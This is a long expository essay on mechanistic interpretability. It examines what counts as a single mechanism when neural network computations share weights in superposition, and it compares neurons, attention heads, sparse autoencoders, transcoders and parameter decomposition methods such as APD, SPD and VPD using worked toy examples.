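# What counts as one mechanism in a neural network whose computations share weights

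## What does it mean for many computations to share the same weights?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually divide a network into mechanisms, which are separable parts of its computation, and work out what each one does. The division would be easy if every computation had its own neurons and weights, but a layer can carry out more separate computations than it has neurons, and then each weight takes part in many of them. It is then unclear what makes something one mechanism rather than several or a fragment of one, and existing definitions conflict.

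### Layers, weights and features

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a grid of numbers called a weight matrix, adds a second list called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each output number is the activation of one neuron. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

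A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues, whose toy model appears below, considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any, but they assumed that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

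A weight matrix reads some directions and writes others. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, reads one direction and writes one. It is the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors u and v, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Applied to an input x, it gives u multiplied by the number v·x, so it measures how far x points along v and writes that amount along u. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed.

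### Five inputs in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. The version used here has five inputs, two hidden dimensions and five outputs. It computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a 2 × 5 matrix. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden plane that represents input i.

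A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. When the inputs were often active together, the model represented the two most important ones and ignored the other three. But when the five inputs were equally important and sparse, each active 5% of the time and zero otherwise, the best solution was a regular pentagon, with all five directions spread evenly around the plane. This is superposition, in which a network uses a set of neurons or dimensions for more features or computations than there are neurons or dimensions in the set.

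The arithmetic is short. Let the five directions have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart. Switch on input 1 alone, at strength 1. The hidden vector is then w₁, and multiplying by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each of the five directions. For unit vectors the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the five values before the bias and the ReLU are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

We want only the first value. The other four are interference, the unwanted effect that computations sharing dimensions have on one another. The ReLU alone would set the two negative values to zero but let both values of 0.31 through. A bias of about −0.31, added before the ReLU, brings those down to zero, so only the first output is nonzero.

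The first output is only 0.69, though, because the bias lowers every output. Lengthening the vectors corrects this. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the first output is exactly 1 and its neighbours are still zero. Elhage and colleagues found that the pentagons learned in training lie off the unit circle, and they give this reason. The correction is exact only for an input of 1 (an input of 0.5 would give about 0.28), so the values in a trained model have to be a compromise.

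Several inputs at once are harder. With unit vectors and the bias of −0.31, the results are these:

| Active inputs | Before bias and ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring inputs are active together, the network recovers both well. When inputs 1 and 3 are active together, it produces an output for input 2, which was off. No readout could fix this, because w₁ + w₃ equals 0.62 times w₂. The scheme works only because inputs are rarely active together. If each input is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 2% of all cases, or a tenth of the cases where any input is active.

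Even good training can't reduce this interference, because five features in a plane must interfere at least this much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit vectors when there are more vectors than dimensions, and the pentagon meets it exactly.

### Storing and computing

The toy model only stores features and reproduces them as output. Its features share the two hidden dimensions, but each column of W still serves a single input. If we add a layer that acts on those two dimensions, all four entries of its 2×2 matrix will act on all five features. Real networks mostly do what this added layer does, which is to compute other features from features that already overlap.

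A standard example is logical AND. Suppose a network must compute the AND of every pair of features, each of which is on or off. One ReLU neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. With a separate neuron for each pair, a thousand features would take 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use far fewer. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are on. The average of the neurons whose subsets contain both features 3 and 8 then approximates the AND of those two features. Some of those neurons also fire for other pairs, but the error is small if few features are on at a time. The network therefore computes each pair's AND with many neurons that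 other pairs also use.

Networks can compute features in superposition, but this takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for tasks such as pairwise ANDs, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, whereas storing them can take as few as log m′. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is close to the number of weights in an n×n matrix. The bound holds for an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, given suitable parameters. Hänni and colleagues could go below it because they fixed one task, computing the AND of every pair of m features. Their theorem for inputs already in superposition needs only about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, for about m²/2 outputs, though their abstract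 gives the more cautious m^(2/3). More recently, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide a stored vector must be for a layer to read every pairwise AND from it. If k of m features are active and k grows slowly enough relative to m, the width is between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on how one counts errors and sets the bias. Each AND also has its own readout unit, and the width doesn't include those units. All of these results concern very large networks, and the constants can be very large too. For one of the Hänni constructions, Shi and colleagues put a factor in the formula at about 25 billion when there are a million features.

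Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable from its activations, to within a small error. No one trained the layer to compute these ANDs, and nothing downstream depends on them. Being able to read a computation from a layer therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find mechanisms by looking for readable outputs.

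### Why the weights do not say where one computation ends

Bushnaq and Mendel took the step from single logic gates to whole small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. Some of their mathematics was wrong, and a sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repairs it. The repaired construction places T small networks, or circuits, inside one large network that is too narrow to give each circuit neurons of its own. From the second layer on, the weight matrix of the large network is a sum with one term per circuit:

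W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

In this formula wₜ stands for the circuit's own small weight matrix, Uₜ extracts the circuit's activations from the large layer, and Eₜ spreads the results back over the large layer's neurons. The number of circuits that fit grows with the square of the large network's width, so in step with its number of weights, while the number of features it could merely store grows exponentially. (The framework has had one hand-coded test, in *Rotations in Superposition*. It worked when T was below roughly 0.004 times the square of the ratio of the two widths. On that figure the large network must be over 250 times as wide as the small ones before any superposition takes place, and the test networks left little room for it.)

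Here the circuits are known because someone put them there. Each circuit contributes a term to the summed weights, and that term remains even when the current input doesn't use the circuit and its activations are switched off. A researcher with a trained network has only the sum, which isn't enough to determine the terms, just as 12 could be the sum of 5 and 7 or of 4 and 8.

The pentagon matrix shows how bad this is. One way to write it is as five rank-one pieces,

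W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ + w₄e₄ᵀ + w₅e₅ᵀ,

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each piece reads one input and writes that input's direction in the plane. This looks like five mechanisms. But W has only two rows, and one can just as well take a piece for each row. The first piece writes to the horizontal axis and reads all five inputs with weights (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The second writes to the vertical axis and reads them with weights (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95). These two pieces also sum to W, exactly, with nothing left over.

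Turning the two axes by any angle also gives a new pair of pieces with the same sum. If a matrix is a product UV, then each column of U multiplied by the matching row of V is a rank-one piece, and the pieces sum to the matrix. Inserting any invertible matrix A together with its inverse gives UV = (UA)(A⁻¹V), which leaves the product unchanged but may change all the pieces. Since there are infinitely many choices of A, there are infinitely many decompositions, and the same method gives infinitely many sets of five pieces for the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues used a version of this argument between layers. Applying an invertible matrix to a network's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and the inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model in which every coordinate of the embedding means something different.

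The singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as mutually perpendicular rank-one pieces ranked by size, does not solve this problem. For the pentagon, the two sizes are equal, so every rotation of the axes gives an equally valid answer. The more serious problem is that the method never returns more pieces than the rank of the matrix, so it could not find five mechanisms in a plane even if there were five.

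So the reason to favour one division over another has to come from outside the weights, and the obvious candidate is the network's behaviour on actual inputs. This is usually tested by ablation, which means removing a part of the network, wholly or partly, and seeing whether the output changes. When only input 2 is on, deleting the other four pieces of W in the five-piece division changes nothing, since each of them reads an input that is zero. In the two-piece division, deleting the vertical piece shrinks the hidden vector from (0.31, 0.95) to (0.31, 0), and after the bias and the ReLU every output is zero. Under this division, four of the five inputs need both pieces.

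That seems to favor five pieces, but only because the inputs mostly arrive one at a time. If all five inputs were always active in varying amounts, every piece in either division would always be needed, and two pieces would be the simpler account of the same matrix. In the second matrix, Wᵀ, one piece writes output 2. When input 1 is on, deleting that piece changes the output's value before the bias from 0.31 to 0. The final output stays the same only because of the bias and the ReLU. Without the bias, the piece would count as active on an input unrelated to it.

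A definition of a mechanism has to specify which of these facts matter. One proposal defines a mechanism as a low-rank piece of the weights, one of a set of simple pieces that sum to the original matrices (parameter decomposition methods search for such sets). Another defines it by its causal role, as whatever one cannot remove on particular inputs without changing the output. A third treats it as a unit of the shortest description of what the network does over its data, so whether to count two pieces or five depends on which description takes fewer bits. Some hold that a mechanism is a step in the algorithm the network carries out, whether or not that step matches any simple piece of the weights.

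## Why do neurons, attention heads and activation features not settle the question?

The simplest answer would be to count each part of a network's architecture as one mechanism. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations with a weight matrix and a nonlinear function, as above, and then multiplies them by a second matrix. An attention layer uses several attention heads in parallel to carry information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

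### Neurons

One advantage of using neurons as units is that their axes aren't arbitrary. The pentagon's hidden plane had no special axes, so we could rotate them freely. We can't do this when a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, because rotating the axes before applying the function changes its output. With ReLU, the only changes we can undo afterwards are reordering and rescaling the neurons.

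But a special axis need not be a mechanism. In the networks of Hänni and colleagues, each AND uses many neurons and each neuron helps with many ANDs. It is less clear how far trained language models share neurons in this way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on openings such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are" rather than "is". They scored each neuron's contribution to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all others to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost completely, and ablating them almost abolished it. Earlier work had mostly looked at the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, where the axes are arbitrary again. About a hundred times as many units were needed there.

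Neurons still don't divide the computation into mechanisms, even though they do better than their reputation suggests. In a second task, the chat version of the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. The "Texas" group has two neurons and the "say a capital" group has four, so one step takes several neurons. The neurons also respond to things outside this task. One in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

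### Attention heads

The evidence against heads is more direct. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds only 14 candidates for a head with a single role in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which suggests that about 90% of its heads do at least two things. The count depends on people judging whether a head's activity has a common theme, and they may have missed some themes. But one head was tested directly. It copies digits and also predicts base64 (data encoded as text) at the end of web addresses. On test sets for both tasks, ablating this head affected the model's performance more than ablating any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that both continues ordered series and completes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation," either "Second" or "FLC" could come next, so one input can involve both roles,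 and ablation can't separate them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point, that removing such a head shows that it matters but not what it is for.

One computation can also span several heads. An attention layer computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and each head has its own section of both vectors. The better the two sections match, the more information that head brings over from the earlier token. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to split the query and key matrices of a small language model into subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. In the model's second attention layer, which has six heads, VPD found 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use. Each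 writes a vector of 768 numbers, 128 per head. Most of these subcomponents had weight in every head, whereas one that belonged to a single head would have values close to zero in the other five blocks.

Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this "weak evidence" of computation across heads, because nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head, and weight in a head need not affect where that head attends. They also ablated query subcomponents one at a time. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any of the others had no visible effect on it. That is much better evidence, but it concerns one behaviour. Another query subcomponent, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has nearly all its weight in two heads. A single head can also have more than one behaviour. The head that attends most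 to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention, and some of the rest goes to punctuation. Heads and behaviours therefore don't match one to one.

### Features learned from activations

If the parts supplied by the architecture fail, one can try to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector x, computes a much longer vector f, and uses f to rebuild x:

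f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training rewards an accurate x̂ and penalises activity in f, so only a few entries of f are nonzero at once. Each entry is a learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction.

This describes what the activations contain but leaves out how the network computes them. A transcoder uses the same two formulas with a different target: it reads what goes into an MLP layer and learns to predict what comes out. Each of its features therefore has an encoder vector e, which it reads, and a decoder vector d, which it writes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that feature i in one layer contributes

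zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to feature j in a later layer at the same token, not counting routes through attention heads. Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, which depends on the input. The dot product doesn't. It comes from the weights alone and holds for every input. The same trick works on the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens that feed it most strongly include "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so one can guess that it responds to Polish surnames without running the model on any text.

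This suggests defining a mechanism as a link between an input feature and an output feature, though nobody explicitly proposed that definition. Anthropic (2025) described its interpretability team's method in the same order, with features first and then the circuits through which they interact. Under this definition, the pentagon has five mechanisms if the only features listed are the five inputs.

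### The list depends on its length

That proviso is hard to meet. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from longer lists into shorter ones. If a added feature helped the shorter list reconstruct the activations, it carried information that list had lacked. Some features did, so the shorter lists were incomplete. For example, the list of 1,536 has a feature for "make sure", and the list of 768 has nothing like it. On text where that feature is active, the shorter list's error rises by 0.59 and the longer list's by 0.29.

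Long lists have a different fault. Suppose that the activations encode a colour and a shape, with three options for each. Six features can cover every case with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. Because training penalises active features, a long enough list will tend to include one for "blue square" even if the network handles blue and square separately.

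To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. It rewrote the "Albert Einstein" feature as a sum of features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model was given descriptions of the parts and picked the correct whole from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so part of the Einstein feature may be specific to Einstein. The study also covers only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

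The result still counts against defining mechanisms by links. Suppose a later feature, "has four equal sides", responds to every square. With the list of six features, it has one incoming link, from "square", but with the list of nine it has three, from red, green and blue squares. The definition then gives three mechanisms instead of one, although the network's weights are the same. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders add features in the same way when given longer lists.

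### A substitute need not share the layer's parts

Transcoders would have another problem even if everyone agreed on the length of the list. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder has a different functional form from the layer it replaces. In their model, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, while their larger transcoders have about 32,000 features and use a different nonlinear rule. The transcoder's weights don't sum to the layer's weights, and deleting one of its features doesn't correspond to deleting anything in particular from the layer. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit, or how the network will behave on data unlike the transcoder's training data.

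Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a case small enough to check by hand. The layer computes absolute values, with two neurons for each entry of the input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same vector p, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p. We can build such a feature as p · ReLU(p·x − 2). On p the dot product is 3, so the feature outputs exactly p, and one active feature replaces three. The layer itself does not treat p specially. For an input of (2, 2, 2, 0, …), which is outside the training range, the layer outputs 2 in each of the first three places, while our feature alone outputs 4.

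Olah presents this as an informal note and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He also argues that transcoders can't go too far wrong, because each one must match the true activations after a single nonlinear step. In the toy case, he removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. But he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small responses unrelated to the active feature.

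### Should mechanisms come before features?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025), who also co-authored the Leask study and VPD, proposed reversing the order by defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The mechanisms are parameter components, which are vectors with one entry for every weight in the network. The components must sum to the network's weights, each must be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any input.

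If a feature only has to be readable, the random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues has one for every pairwise AND. On Sharkey's definition, it has features only for the ANDs that some mechanism responds to. This definition also removes the puzzle about heads, since a parameter component can include weights from several heads or layers.

In the comments under the essay, Adam Shai argued that this was not a new foundation. He copied Sharkey's passage, replaced "Parameter Decomposition" with "Activation Decomposition", and took mechanisms to be circuits of linearly decomposed activations, and the passage still made sense. Shai added that people who call features fundamental usually mean representations that matter to the network's computation, which is why they test them with interventions. Sharkey answered that he had not claimed a new paradigm and that the resemblance was unsurprising,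 since parameter decomposition keeps most of the older ideas and tries to fix their problems. He still thought the approach would clear up some of the confusion about what a feature is.

Shai's substitution shows that the reversal settles little by itself, because anyone with a definition of mechanisms can define features from it. But if a mechanism is a circuit of features and a feature is whatever activates a mechanism, the definitions are circular. A learned list of features avoids the circularity, but then the length of the list matters again. Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because it can start without a list of features. It still can't rely on the sum alone, as the pentagon showed, so the result depends on what "few" and "simple" mean.

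### The case for staying with activations

The best reasons for staying with activations are practical. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas the language model that VPD decomposed has 67 million parameters and four layers. Parameter pieces are also not clearly easier to understand than activation features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged features without knowing their origin and found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model pick out the one input in a set that did not activate a given unit. On this test, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, but only after the researchers had discounted inputs on which a subcomponent mattered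 very little.

Different activation methods have also produced matching results. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the Dallas question and studied it with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers. Arora and colleagues found the same six groups in another company's model, using plain neurons. They chose their 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to expect, so the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their interventions are more convincing. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named a different state's capital. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead.

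*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known circuits, that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. A transcoder that shows no middle step may therefore have missed one, but this fault gives much less reason to doubt a middle step that the transcoder does show, such as Texas.

This may be enough for many purposes. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the length of the feature list to suit the task, and Olah thinks many flaws are forgivable when the aim is only to describe what the activations contain. But the two Dallas studies agree about groups, and a group in Llama has from two to six neurons. Arora and colleagues say the field still needs a principled way to decide which neurons belong together.

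## Is a mechanism a low-rank piece of the weights?

We can avoid deciding which neurons belong together by dividing the weights directly, into pieces such as Sharkey's parameter components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest argument for these components and introduced the first method for finding them, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

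### The case for parameter space

The weights of a network, written as one long list, form a single vector in parameter space. Training adjusts this vector until the network works, so parameter space is a natural place to look for what training has built. Braun and colleagues start from the fact that the full vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing. A mechanism should do part of what the network does, so they look for it among the vectors in between.

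For example, the pentagon network has 20 weights, counting W and Wᵀ separately. Its component for input 2 is such a vector, with four nonzero entries: 0.31 and 0.95 in the second column of W, and the same two numbers in the second row of Wᵀ. If we set every other weight to zero and keep the bias of −0.31, the network still turns input 2 into an output of 0.69 in position 2, and the other four inputs have no effect.

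A component can span several neurons, heads or layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons scattered over several layers. They contend that a single vector in parameter space still holds this fact. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and deleting the vector would not change the output on any other input. Parameter space can also hold more components than there are neurons, as superposition requires, and components that act on several dimensions at once.

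The argument is weaker than it looks because "in between" is loosely defined. Braun and colleagues suggest that a vector is in between if it is shorter than the full vector and has a positive cosine similarity to it, meaning that the two point at least slightly the same way. Half of all shorter vectors meet that test, including the full vector with every weight halved. The components' outputs also don't add up the way their vectors do. For example, the part of input 2's component that lies in the first matrix produces no output by itself, because the second matrix is then zero. So parameter space can contain mechanisms, but we need further requirements to identify which vectors are mechanisms.

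### Three requirements

Braun and colleagues impose the same three that Sharkey named. The components P₁ to P_C must sum to the network's own parameter vector θ*:

P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C = θ*.

APD trains the components so that the mean squared difference between their sum and the original network's weights is small. This requirement, called parameter faithfulness, is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

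The network should also need as few components as possible on any one input. APD estimates how much each component influences the network's output, adds up only the most influential ones, and trains that sum to reproduce the output.

Finally, each component should be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as one component. We still need the previous requirement, because without it each weight could be its own component.

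Simplicity is where rank comes in. For an input x, Braun and colleagues would like to minimise

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_{c,l}),

where P_{c,l} is the part of component c that lies in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on x and 0 if it isn't. A component therefore costs more if it spans more directions or more matrices. But rank comes only in whole numbers, and training works by small adjustments, which almost never change it. APD uses a smoother quantity instead:

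Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_{l,m} |λ_{c,l,m}|^p, with p between 0 and 1.

The λs are the singular values of P_{c,l}, the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces in its singular value decomposition. The sum of their p-th powers is the Schatten p-norm raised to the power p. When p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has rank 2, but its sum is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, close to the sum of 1 for a rank-one matrix with singular value 1.

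However, the penalty also depends on the size of the singular values. A rank-one matrix with a singular value of 9 has a penalty of 3, while a rank-two matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of only 2. Shrinking a component also lowers the penalty without making the component simpler, and shrunken parameters were one of APD's faults.

### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) say in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD's successor, SPD, avoids that shrinkage. They replaced APD mainly for practical reasons. APD's users have to guess how many components will be active on a typical input, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and even in toy models APD found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

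SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ.

A subcomponent is still a vector in parameter space if we fill in zeros for all the other matrices, but it takes far less room to store as a pair of vectors u and v. VPD decomposed 24 matrices of a language model, with about 28 million weights in total, and the researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as pairs takes about 121 million numbers, compared with about 1.1 trillion for full-length vectors.

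A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank because they needn't be linearly independent, as with the pentagon's five pieces in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD 1,024 subcomponents for each 768 × 768 value matrix (the matrix that determines what information an attention layer moves), and 3,072 for the first matrix of each MLP layer, whose rank can't exceed 768. They allowed only 512 for each query and key matrix, which is too few to add up exactly to a 768 × 768 matrix of full rank. VPD therefore gives every matrix a leftover term, equal to whatever the subcomponents miss, and trains it to be small and unnecessary. Deleting all the leftover terms raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

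In a subcomponent uvᵀ, v is the read direction and u is the write direction. Bushnaq and colleagues edited their model by hand using these directions. In the third layer they found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept v and replaced u with a direction that makes the model predict "o", so the model wrote surprised faces when completing emoticons.

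The edit worked, which suggests that v captures something that functions as a unit in the model. It is only one example, though, chosen because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. Conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the wanted change and its side effects than the edit did.

Finding the right rank-one pieces of the weights is not enough to find the mechanisms, because it gives too many mechanisms in some cases and too few in others. This counts against the reasoning in SPD, where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey saw no need for a separate simplicity requirement because every subcomponent is already rank one and sits in a single matrix.

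### When one mechanism needs two pieces

One of the toy models in the SPD work is the superposition model with an identity matrix inserted between W and Wᵀ. The identity matrix returns the hidden vector unchanged. It has rank 2, so we need at least two rank-one pieces to make it, and any two perpendicular directions will do. Here are two ways to write it:

| Division | First piece | Second piece |
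|---|---|---|
| Along the axes | (1, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 1) |
| At 45 degrees | (½, ½; ½, ½) | (½, −½; −½, ½) |

(A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.) In both cases, deleting one of the pieces flattens the whole pentagon onto a line.

We could again split this matrix into five pieces, one for each input. The pieces ⅖wᵢwᵢᵀ sum exactly to the identity. When input 1 is on, its own piece returns only 0.4 of w₁, the pieces for its two neighbours together add 0.08, and the two on the far side add 0.52. If we kept only the first piece, output 1 would fall from 0.69 to 0.09. Every input therefore needs all five pieces, which is worse than needing two.

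The bias and the ReLU could remove the overlaps between the five pieces in Wᵀ, but the overlaps carry most of the signal in the identity matrix.

We can choose two pieces that do slightly better than an arbitrary pair. One piece can write w₁ and not respond to input 2, while the other writes w₂ and does not respond to input 1. Then inputs 1 and 2 each use only one piece, and the other three inputs use both. But we could have chosen any two of the five inputs, so ten pairs of pieces are equally good and none is the single right one.

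A rotation has the same problem. Suppose a network represents the months as twelve points around a circle, and one of its matrices moves each month forward by three, which is a quarter turn. The matrix has rank 2, so it can be split into two rank-one pieces. One piece could read the horizontal axis and write the vertical one, and the other could read the vertical axis and write the horizontal one with its sign reversed. Together, they correctly move a month at 30 degrees to 120 degrees. The first piece alone gives a shorter vector at 90 degrees, which is not a smaller shift in months or any other operation we would recognise as part of a calendar. If we count rank-one pieces, we get two mechanisms where there seems to be one.

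APD could in principle return the whole identity matrix as one component. The rank penalty is 2 for either one rank-two component or two active rank-one components, so the preference for few components favours the single component. In practice, APD had difficulty decomposing this model, while Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD decomposed it relatively easily.

SPD returns only rank-one pieces, so the remedy is to group them afterwards. A full parameter component is then a sum of subcomponents, from one matrix or several, that the network tends to need on the same inputs. Any pair we might have started with sums to the same identity matrix, so the arbitrary choice does no harm. Grouping by eye worked for SPD's toy models because their mechanisms were already known. VPD groups subcomponents automatically by comparing how many bits it takes to describe different groupings. In the language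 model, for example, it grouped a value subcomponent in the second layer with two in the third, all of which matter mainly on opening angle brackets.

I would not lean too heavily on this remedy yet.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used grouping in their analysis of the language model, because most subcomponents seemed interpretable without it. A rotation among the ungrouped subcomponents would still show up as two mechanisms. Their procedure also compares subcomponents only at the same token, so it could miss a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that always work together but at different tokens. Grouping also changes the definition of a mechanism, since two subcomponents now count as one mechanism if the network needs them together, regardless of rank.

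### When one piece holds several mechanisms

The opposite failure appears in a toy model called ping-pong superposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues credit to a 2025 work by Gibson. It fits 64 circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Each circuit is rank one, and only one is ever active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that start from the same neurons or end at the same neurons. If eight pieces share a write direction u, their sum is

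uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ,

which is again a rank-one matrix. The same happens if they share a read direction.

This merged piece is necessary on exactly the inputs where one of the eight circuits is necessary. So we can describe the matrix with 8 pieces or with 64, and either way each input uses one rank-one piece. Neither the rank nor the number of active pieces is a reason to separate the circuits. But leaving them merged makes each circuit harder to understand, because anyone studying it also has to deal with weights that belong to seven others.

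Something similar seems to happen in trained models. Suppose circuit A reads direction a and writes u, while an unrelated circuit B reads b and writes −u. Their sum is u(a − b)ᵀ, a single rank-one piece that performs A's computation when the activations' component along a − b is positive and B's when it is negative. In some VPD decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw indications that certain subcomponents took part in several unrelated computations, usually two, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along the read direction or strongly against it. They don't say how common this was.

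However, a subcomponent that works with both signs isn't necessarily two mechanisms. If it makes "her" more likely when positive and "his" more likely when negative, it could reasonably count as one mechanism. The evidence for counting two is that the computations are unrelated, which is a judgement about what they do.

### Charging more for frequent use

These mixed subcomponents helped to motivate an extra penalty in VPD, which SPD did not have. For each subcomponent c, let s_c be the number of tokens in a training batch on which the network needs it. (VPD uses a learned score between 0 and 1, its causal importance, where this account uses yes or no.) The frequency penalty is proportional to

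Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

Because of the logarithm, one piece that the network needs on many tokens costs more than two pieces that divide those tokens between them. For 1,000 tokens, the sums are as follows:

| Pieces | Tokens that need each piece | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,967 |
| 2 | 500, with no overlap | 8,969 |
| 8 | 125, with no overlap | 6,977 |
| 2 | the same 1,000 | 19,934 |

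The first row is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), and the second is twice 500 × log₂(501). Separating two unrelated circuits lowers the penalty by about 10%, and separating a ping-pong group of eight lowers it by about 30%. The last row shows that splitting a piece into two that the network always uses together doubles the penalty, which is why the penalty doesn't break up everything.

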